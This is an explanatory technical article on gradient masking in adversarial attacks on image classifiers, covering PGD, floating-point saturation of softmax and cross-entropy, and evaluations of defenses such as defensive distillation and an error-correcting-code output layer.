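# Gradient masking from log-softmax and from JPEG-style layers, and how to tell it from real robustness

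## Gradient attacks on classifiers and the meaning of gradient masking

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well but do badly on deliberately altered ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a change too small to see could switch one network's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". Such an image is an adversarial example, an input changed within an allowed limit so that the classifier mislabels it.

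Most methods of finding these images use the classifier's gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. These methods fail when the classifier has no adversarial examples within the limit. They also fail when it has many but the gradient does not lead near them, which is called gradient masking. The attack's score alone may not show which is the case, and researchers have repeatedly published masked classifiers as robust ones.

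### From pixels to a loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The logit margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, which is 3 in this example.

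Cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the prediction is. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.066 if the first class is correct and 3.07 if the second is. Training changes the network's weights to lower this loss over many images. An attack raises the loss on one image by changing the image while the weights stay fixed.

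Training a network and attacking it both use backpropagation to compute derivatives. A network is a chain of functions, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the loss as a product of the layers' derivatives, which backpropagation multiplies together from the output towards the input. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights. An attack continues the multiplication back to the pixels to get the input gradient, ∇ₓL. Because the derivatives are multiplied, a layer whose derivative is zero blocks any gradient that would pass through it. That layer may be at the output, like softmax, or at the input, like a JPEG compression step.

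### The attacker's limits and the PGD step

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most of the work discussed here, the attacker tries to make the classifier output any wrong label. The attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation limit. For example, a limit of 8/255 lets a pixel with value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale move anywhere between 92 and 108. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defense (a "white-box" setting), but not the random numbers that a defense draws when it runs.

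Real attackers don't have to respect a per-pixel limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a well-defined minimum, because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The standard attack in this setting is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. One step reads:

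xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the current image, y the correct label and α the step size. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and implementations also keep pixels within the valid image scale. If the pixel of value 100 has a gradient entry of −0.0003 and α is 2/255, one step takes it to 98. If the sign stays negative, the pixel reaches 92 after four steps, and the projection stops it from going lower. An attack typically runs tens or hundreds of steps from a random point inside the limit, then repeats this from other points and keeps the best result.

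*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives a general form of the justification for using the gradient's sign. To first order, a small move v raises the loss by the sum of vᵢgᵢ over all pixels, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. If each vᵢ can be anything from −1 to 1, the sum is largest when every vᵢ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of gᵢ. The attack therefore moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry equally far, whether that entry is 10⁻³⁰ or 10. It does not move a pixel whose entry is exactly zero, so the difference between tiny and zero matters a good deal for classifiers that run in finite-precision arithmetic.

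### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the limit. Papers often use the same name for the accuracy left after a particular attack, which is a different quantity. Computing robust accuracy by brute force would require trying every allowed version of each test image. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a limit of 8/255 allows 17 whole-number settings for most of them, which makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ candidates. Attacks search for a misclassified candidate without trying them all.

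A successful attack proves that a classifier is not robust on that image, because anyone can check the adversarial example. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. If a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong without an attack and an attack breaks another 30, its robust accuracy on that sample is at most 60%. The true figure could be as low as zero, and further attacks can lower the upper bound but not raise it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noting that one working attack is enough to break a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

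In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack as the expected loss under the worst allowed change minus the loss that the attack causes. Nobody can compute this exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. A denoising network placed in front of an ImageNet classifier had 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation and 0% under their attack. The accuracy of a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples fell only from 47% to just under 47%.

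Mądry and colleagues had real evidence that a failed PGD attack should count towards robustness. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Such points do exist on some networks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, for one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, a different attack gave an upper bound on robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points below the bound from a PGD attack.

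The bound also holds only if the attack's changes stay within the allowed limit. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of their evaluation, in which a bug produced changes ten times larger than the limit. With the bug fixed, their attack still reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

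### Gradient masking

The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The paper applies it to defenses that construct a model which "does not have useful gradients", and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. A slight change to the input almost never changes which training image is most similar, so the gradient of the output is zero nearly everywhere. The classifier still makes mistakes, but an attacker can't find them by following its gradient.

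Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) illustrate this in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* with a thought experiment in which a classifier that reported "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". An attacker could use the probabilities to find which small changes push the picture towards "cat", but can't do this from the label alone. The classifier still labels as "cat" every image it did before, so the set of adversarial examples is the same.

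Papernot and colleagues also showed how an attacker gets around the missing gradient. The attacker sends chosen images to the target, records the labels, trains a smooth substitute network on them, and attacks the substitute. Many of the resulting images fool the target as well. They tested this on a digit classifier trained on one-step adversarial examples, with changes limited to 0.15 on a 0-to-1 scale. At an attack strength of 0.3, a direct gradient attack succeeded on 10% of images, but images from the substitute succeeded on 39%, so the direct attack had missed existing errors. When they trained the classifier with a limit of 0.3 instead, both success rates fell to around 1%. They interpreted these results as gradient masking in the first classifier and real protection against the substitute attack in the second.

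The gradient masking in that experiment was unintentional. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reports that learning algorithms arrive at masking fairly easily when researchers train them to resist attack without further instruction. Masking can also occur without a defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary trained networks for voting data and traces them to the limits of floating-point numbers.

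Later definitions of gradient masking differ in scope. *Busting the Paper Ballot* defines it by a gradient that the attack estimates incorrectly. This is too narrow, because the nearest-neighbour classifier's gradient is zero and estimating it correctly doesn't help the attack. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the local gradient direction is a useful guide to the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. That test covers both absent gradients and gradients that point the wrong way. Because it defines masking by how the gradient relates to errors that exist, it also allows a network to be partly robust and partly masked. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) accordingly treats masking as a matter of degree.

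### Three classifiers with one input

A toy example shows how different the causes of a failed attack can be. The input is a single number x, originally 0, which the attacker can change to any value from −1 to 1. There are two classes, and the lead is the correct class's logit minus the other's. The classifier is right when the lead is positive, and the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−lead)), rises exactly when the lead falls. The attacker runs PGD from x = 0 with steps of 0.01.

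| | Robust | Flat | Jagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at x | 3 − x | 3 below x = 0.8, then −3 | 3 − 3.5x + 0.3 sin(20x) |
| Errors within the limit | none | from 0.8 to 1 | from about 0.81 to 1 |
| Slope of the lead at 0 | −1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Where PGD ends | x = 1 | x = 0 | near x = −0.05 |
| Lead at that point | 2 | 3 | about 2.9 |

The attack failed in all three runs, and a results table would record them identically. On the robust classifier, the attack reached the worst allowed point, which the classifier still labeled correctly. On the flat one, the attack never moved because the gradient was zero, and the sign of zero is zero. On the jagged one, the gradient was nonzero but pointed away from the error, and the attack followed it into a small dip in the lead, where it bounced back and forth.

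Different remedies suit the two masked cases. The jagged classifier's lead is 4.9 at −0.5 and 1.1 at 0.5, so measuring over a wide enough interval recovers the true downward trend. The flat classifier's lead is 3 at both points, so the same measurement shows no trend. A smooth substitute would help there because it would have to slope down towards the boundary at 0.8. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates masking with a one-dimensional pair of this kind. Random guessing would also work, since a tenth of the allowed interval is misclassified and twenty random starts would hit that part with a probability of about 88%. Guessing can fail on images, which have thousands of inputs, because the misclassified region can be too small a share of the space to find this way.

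*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found jagged loss surfaces in adversarially trained networks by plotting the loss along each network's own gradient and along an adversarial direction taken from another network. The loss curves sharply near the data points, enough to send a one-step attack to images that the network still classifies correctly.

### Obfuscated gradients and their three kinds

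Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term. They speak of obfuscated gradients where the design of a defense necessarily causes masking, and set this apart from networks that learn misleading gradients during training. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, they found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. They distinguish three kinds:

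- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. A non-differentiable operation can cause them, and so can numerical instability. The attacker's remedy is BPDA, which runs the real layer forward and differentiates a smooth stand-in backward.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, so that a single draw misrepresents the average. Zhang and colleagues saw a very spiky loss surface become much smoother once they froze the randomness. The remedy is to average over many draws, a method known as EOT.
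- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise mostly in defenses that feed a network's output back in as input many times over. The whole loop then behaves like one extremely deep network. Fifty successive factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵. Here the attacker changes variables so as to avoid differentiating through the loop.

Under this scheme, a JPEG step, which has no useful derivative because it rounds numbers, falls in the same category as a classifier whose output layer loses its gradient to rounding error. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) repeats this grouping and adds that masking from numerical error is the unintentional kind.

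*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) distinguishes "gradient-shattering components such as JPEG compression" from components that weaken the flow of gradients. It describes an added log-softmax, the logarithm of the softmax probabilities, as an operation known to reduce that flow. The distinction is reasonable in exact arithmetic, because softmax is smooth and its derivative shrinks towards zero without reaching it, whereas the rounding in JPEG compression has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

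The attack, however, uses a gradient computed with finite precision. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares a staircase function, which rounds its input to fixed levels, with a sigmoid unit so saturated that its gradient rounds to zero. The two have a similar effect on a gradient-based measurement, and the sign step in PGD treats both zeros the same way. From here on, "shattered" therefore has the wider sense used by Athalye and colleagues: a gradient that is missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. The term does not cover the jagged classifier, whose gradient is masked even though its operations are all smooth and numerically stable.

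## How softmax and cross-entropy lose the gradient in floating-point arithmetic

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as a classifier grows more confident but never reaches zero. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding sets first one part of a confident classifier's gradient to zero and then the rest.

### The gradient at the logits

Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives, for correct class y:

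L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second part with respect to any logit zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The first part contributes −1 for the correct class only. So the gradient is p_y − 1 for the correct class and pₖ for each of the others. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the gradient components are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. They add up to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

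Backpropagation multiplies each term by the slope of its logit with respect to the pixels and adds the results:

∇ₓL = Σₖ≠y pₖ (∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y)

Every term in this sum contains the probability of a wrong class, which is at most e⁻ᵐ when the logit margin is m. Multiplying the logits 4, 1 and 0 by 10 leaves the label unchanged but shrinks the largest term from 0.064 to about 10⁻¹³. The softmax is then saturated, meaning that it is so close to its limit that its slope is nearly zero.

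Training can produce such logits even without a defense. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once a network classifies every training example correctly, its updates mostly scale up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. In their experiments, mainly on modular arithmetic, this continued until the gradient from many training examples was zero and learning stopped. Learning stopped earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic.

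### Two thresholds in 32-bit arithmetic

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, while numbers as small as 10⁻³⁷ still have full precision. The true-class and wrong-class terms of the gradient therefore round to zero at very different logit margins.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. Standard code first subtracts the largest logit to keep the exponentials from overflowing, which leaves 0, −18 and −18. The exponentials are then 1, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Their exact sum is about 1.00000003, but the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is 1. The correct class therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the true-class term of the gradient is 1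 − 1 = 0 instead of −3.0 × 10⁻⁸. The wrong-class terms are still 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ each, because the code never subtracts 1 from them.

With two classes, the true-class term disappears when the logit margin m reaches 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. At that point e⁻ᵐ has dropped to 2⁻²⁴, half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number. Prieto and colleagues put the cutoff at the full gap, which would give 15.9, but 16.6 is correct under ordinary rounding to the nearest number. With more classes, the exponentials of all the wrong classes add up, so the threshold margin can be higher, by at most 2.2 for ten classes.

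The wrong-class terms last until the exponential underflows. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic as about e⁻¹⁰³·³, and the smallest with full precision as about e⁻⁸⁷·³. Numbers between the two are called subnormal, and some hardware replaces them with zero to save time. On that hardware, the wrong-class terms vanish at a margin of about 87. On other hardware, they last until a margin of 104, where the exponential falls below half the smallest positive number and rounds to zero.

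| Number format | True-class term is zero above | Wrong-class terms are zero above |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (fp16) | 7.6 | 9.7 to 17.3 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87 to 104 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708 to 745 |

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives 16.64, 103.28 and 744.44 as the margins at which the whole gradient vanishes in 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats. These are the logarithms of the smallest subnormal numbers, so they fit the last column. The 16-bit figure equals the 32-bit rounding threshold because both come from 2⁻²⁴.

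Between margins of about 17 and 87, a 32-bit gradient is nonzero but wrong. It still pushes the rival logits up but no longer pushes the correct one down. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) derives the size of the error, showing that the gradient's terms for the logits add up to the total probability of the wrong classes instead of zero. If brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 0.5 and the only rival at a rate of 0.2, the exact gradient is proportional to 0.2 − 0.5, so the attack should darken the pixel. The computed gradient is proportional to 0.2, so the attack brightens it.

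### Why the sign step needs a nonzero number

PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so saturation alone doesn't stop it. It still takes full steps at a margin of 60, where the runner-up's term is about 9 × 10⁻²⁷. At a margin of 110, the term is exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so PGD doesn't change any pixels.

Yu and Xu tested this by rescaling the logits at every step of an attack to hold the margin at a chosen value. When the margin was above the underflow threshold, accuracy was the same under attack as on unaltered images.

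Two details can make the failure happen sooner. First, backpropagation multiplies the tiny gradient by the weights of every earlier layer, and small weights can make it underflow. Second, attacks that limit the overall length of the change, rather than the change per pixel, usually divide the gradient by its length. Computing that length requires squaring the entries, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of 10⁻²³ rounds to zero.

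### Three ways to compute the loss

Most libraries offer a fused log-softmax, which computes the logarithm of the probabilities directly from the logits. With M as the largest logit, it is:

log pₖ = (zₖ − M) − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − M)

Subtracting M prevents overflow. *TwinTURBO* (2025) explains that rewriting the logarithm in this way also solves the underflow problem, since the code never takes the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero. A programmer can instead compute the softmax first and then its logarithm, which is the same function in exact arithmetic. A third version is a programming mistake in which the code passes the classifier's probabilities to a loss function that expects logits, so softmax runs twice. This computes a different function, although the code looks similar.

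The table shows the gradients each version computes for two classes in 32-bit arithmetic, with the leading logit's gradient first in each cell. An untargeted attack starts with the loss on the leading class, which is the correct one. A targeted attack, which tries to produce a particular wrong label, uses the loss on the trailing class.

| | Leading class, margin 20 | Leading class, margin 110 | Trailing class, margin 20 | Trailing class, margin 110 |
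|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused log-softmax | 0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Softmax, then log | 0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | invalid |
| Softmax twice | 0, 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 0 | 0, −3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0, 0 |

In the untargeted attack, all three versions, including the fused one, fail at about the same margins. They differ in the targeted attack, where the fused version gives a full-sized gradient at any margin. Taking the logarithm separately works until the probability underflows, and then the code multiplies infinity by zero. Applying softmax twice removes the full-sized gradient, because the inner softmax is saturated whichever class the loss uses.

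Programmers sometimes avoid the infinity by clipping probabilities to a range such as 10⁻⁷ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Clipping has a derivative of zero outside that range, so an untargeted attack loses all its gradient at a margin of about 16 instead of 87 or more.

In exact arithmetic, applying log-softmax a second time changes nothing. The first application outputs the logarithms of probabilities that add up to one, so the second subtracts log Σⱼ pⱼ = log 1 = 0. Cross-entropy loss applies log-softmax to its input, so adding a log-softmax layer to the end of a classifier changes neither the loss nor the input gradient. Boytsov and colleagues describe an added log-softmax as reducing the flow of gradients, but the operation can't do this by itself when cross-entropy follows it.

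In 32-bit arithmetic, the extra layer can even repair the gradient. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) gives the derivative of log-softmax, which shows that backpropagation through the layer turns each incoming term gₖ into gₖ − pₖ Σⱼ gⱼ. At a margin of 20, the incoming terms are 0 for the true class, whose term has already been lost, and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for the other class. The layer turns them into −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is the correct gradient.

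Barron and colleagues fix the fused operation by computing the loss as log1p( Σⱼ≠y exp(zⱼ − z_y) ), where log1p(s) is a standard routine that evaluates log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny. This preserves the true-class term up to a margin of about 88. Blanchard and colleagues had already recommended log1p for the logarithm in 2019, but they considered it safe to form 1 + s when computing the softmax, since a tiny s hardly affects the probability. However, the gradient of cross-entropy subtracts 1 from that probability, which leaves approximately −s.

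The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps a single score to the range from 0 to 1 and has the same weakness. Its slope is s(1 − s), where s is its output. In 32-bit arithmetic, s rounds to 1 when x exceeds 16.6, so the computed slope is zero. A stable log-sigmoid computes −log(1 + e⁻ˣ) in one step, and *TwinTURBO* recommends returning x when x is very negative. Computing several such operations as separate steps increases the risk of losing the gradient, as in a defense based on error-correcting codes that took a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm.

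### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early defense that masked the gradient by enlarging the logits. It uses a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T before taking exponentials. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure. The defender trains a first network at a high T and uses its probabilities, computed at the same T, as new labels for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same size on those labels, again at the same T. The second network is deployed with T set back to 1, which increases the confidence of its predictions, according to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016).

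The logits that enter the softmax are then T times larger than in training. If training at T = 50 gives a typical margin of 4 after the division, the deployed network has a margin of 200. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), one class then gets a score extremely close to 1 and the others get scores close to 0.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner broke the defense by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the deployed one. They concluded that the distilled network was no more secure than a standard one.

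They also explained why an earlier attack by Papernot had failed even though it avoided the saturated softmax by differentiating the logits. That attack weighted changes in all logits equally. Changing a logit of −100 leaves its probability practically zero, while lowering the largest from 10 to 0 changes the output greatly. Besides avoiding the softmax, an attack therefore needs an objective that rises as the image gets closer to a misclassification.

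### The Max-Mahalanobis defense

The same pattern appeared in the Max-Mahalanobis defense, which trains with a different loss. It trains the network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class, and labels a new image by the nearest centre. Its logits are the negative distances to the centres. The original evaluation used these logits in the usual cross-entropy attack.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. In 32-bit arithmetic, e⁻²⁰⁰ rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient at such a point is also zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance between the image's features and the centre of a wrong class, and minimised it for each wrong class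 in turn. This lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8/255.

Restoring a nonzero gradient was therefore only a small part of a good attack. One likely reason is that the logits of the wrong classes were nearly equal, so the rescaled softmax gave those classes nearly equal weight and the gradient pointed towards a mixture of their centres. The distance loss moves the image towards one centre at a time. The final attack changed the loss and tried every target class, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

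### Losses that work at large margins

Several replacement losses avoid saturation for any classifier that outputs logits. The simplest is the logit-margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced:

L = maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y

The margin loss is the largest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is +1 with respect to that incorrect-class logit and −1 with respect to the correct-class logit, however large the margin is. For logits of 4, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is −3, and for 400, 100 and 0 it is −300.

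The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, divides this by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

L = (maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The result is −0.75 in both examples because a constant that multiplies all the logits cancels out. DLR needs at least three classes.

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and rescaled the logits so that the margin always has a chosen value t:

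L = CE(t · z / Δ, y), with Δ = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎

The code treats Δ as a constant when differentiating. Yu and Xu set t to about 1. Logits of 400, 100 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and 0, with probabilities of 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16, so no term is near a rounding threshold. Unlike the other two losses, this one uses every logit.

They compared the losses in 100-step PGD attacks. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three defended networks still classified correctly at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy that a public benchmark had recorded, using a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

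| Network | Typical margins | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | thousands | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | below 10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |

On the first network, cross-entropy overstated the accuracy by 39 percentage points, and the plain logit-margin loss removed almost all of that error. The network's margins are so large that 64-bit arithmetic would not have helped much. The other two networks don't reach the underflow threshold. Yu and Xu attribute the smaller gains on these networks to rounding errors in the gradient, but their own data cast doubt on this. When they attacked the TRADES network using PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, the accuracy was nearly the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic,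 although 64-bit arithmetic is trillions of times more precise than 16-bit. Rescaling also changes how the softmax divides its weight among the rival classes, which changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic. That could explain the gains without any rounding error.

No replacement loss is best everywhere. On another CIFAR-10 network, from the Robustness software library, attacks using cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 51.56%, lower than attacks using the logit-margin loss (52.07%) or DLR (52.81%). The rescaled loss reduced it further, to 49.84%.

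Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed t = 1 with a value computed at each step. For an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, they choose the t that maximises the factor multiplying the gradient of the margin, which gives:

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B = Σⱼ exp(t*(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)/Δ), and S is the same sum with each exponential multiplied by zⱼ − z₍₁₎. Since B and S contain t*, this is an equation to solve numerically. For two classes it reduces to t* = 1 + exp(−t*), so t* is about 1.28. That is close to 1, and the measured gains over the fixed value are correspondingly small, mostly below 0.1 percentage points. On the two ImageNet networks they tested, the results were slightly worse. On a CIFAR-10 network from a method called MMA training, the new loss left 47.05% accuracy, while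 the benchmark's combination of attacks reached 39.76%, so a numerically sound loss can still miss many adversarial examples.

### Zero gradients in networks without a defense

Large margins also occur in ordinary networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained image classifiers with no defense and no explicit regularization. In one of them, many of the images on which an attack failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. In their comparison, aiming the attack at the second most likely class generally worked better than rescaling the logits. The loss for that class has a strong gradient, which at large margins is the same as the gradient of the logit-margin loss.

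On one CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 4/255, this change lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% and under a one-step attack from 28.66% to 9.93%. On a smaller network, it lowered one-step accuracy by 8.71 percentage points without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and by 4.48 points with it. That fits the explanation that large weights inflate the margins.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* describes a more extreme case. Its networks classify bubbles on scanned ballots as filled or blank, an easy task that they learn almost perfectly. The researchers ran PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and recorded when every entry of the input gradient was exactly zero. On a ResNet-20 trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, this happened at the first step for all 500 marked and all 500 unmarked bubbles. On a small convolutional network, it happened for all 500 marked bubbles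 and none of the unmarked ones. A linear classifier never had a zero gradient on these images. The researchers believed they were the first to observe this in undefended classifiers, but Lee and Chandrakasan had already reported that near-zero losses interfered with attacks on such networks.

The researchers traced the failure by hand for two similar-looking marks. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and its gradient was zero. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a margin of 36.6, and its gradient was nonzero. The first margin is between 87 and 104, so its wrong-class term becomes zero only if the hardware or software discards subnormal numbers. 64-bit arithmetic would have preserved that term, but the researchers did not test it. The second margin is above 16.6, so its true-class term is also lost in 32-bit arithmetic. This may do little harm in a two-class network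 whose logits are nearly equal and opposite, because if their slopes are also equal and opposite, losing one term halves the gradient without changing its sign.

DLR uses a third logit, which a two-class model doesn't have, so the researchers used only its numerator, the logit-margin loss. They ran both losses in APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The table shows the share of 1,000 bubbles that ResNet-20 still classified correctly. The second training set added artificial marks close to the boundary between blank and filled.

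| Training set and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles, logit margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With borderline marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks, logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

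For the network trained with borderline marks, cross-entropy hid a complete lack of robustness at every limit tested. The network trained on clear bubbles may really be robust at 4/255 and 8/255, since the two losses gave the same result at those limits, even though cross-entropy had a zero gradient on every image in the earlier PGD test.

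## The log-softmax case: the error-correcting-code defense

In 2019, Verma and Swami reported in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* that a network with a new kind of output layer kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack that left an ordinary network with 7%. The layer put the network's outputs through a squashing function, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's cross-entropy loss then took a second logarithm. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed most of these operations and cut the accuracy below 5%.

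### Codewords in place of classes

An ordinary classifier has one output per class. Verma and Swami instead gave each class a codeword, a row of N values, each +1 or −1, and trained networks to output the codeword of the image's class. The idea comes from coding theory, where a sender uses codewords that differ in many places so that the receiver can still recognise one after noise has flipped a few bits. Verma and Swami took their codewords from a Hadamard matrix, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. With 32 bits, two classes differ in 16 places, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword still gives the right class after any 7 bits have flipped.

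Four networks with no shared weights each output a quarter of the bits. Verma and Swami hoped that this would make errors in different bits less likely to occur together. Their decoder turns the outputs z into a probability for each class k:

pₖ = max(s · Cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(s · Cᵢ, 0), with s = tanh(z)

Tanh squashes each output into the range from −1 to 1. The score of class k is the dot product s · Cₖ, which adds the bits that agree with the class's codeword Cₖ and subtracts those that disagree. The class with the highest score has the nearest codeword. Taking the maximum of each score and zero prevents negative probabilities.

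Verma and Swami defend this decoder by pointing to how it divides the space of possible outputs. Softmax gives one class almost all the probability for nearly every set of logits, so a small step across a boundary produces a confident mistake. The new decoder gives uncertain predictions over a much larger region, and an attacker has to change many outputs to get from one confident class to another. They reasoned that this takes a larger change to the image, as long as the outputs are about as sensitive to the pixels as an ordinary network's, and they had observed similar sensitivity on several datasets.

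The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with PGD at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit codewords, tanh | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Four networks, 16-bit codewords, tanh | 88.8% | 51.5% |
| Four networks, 32-bit codewords, tanh | 89.1% | 57.4% |
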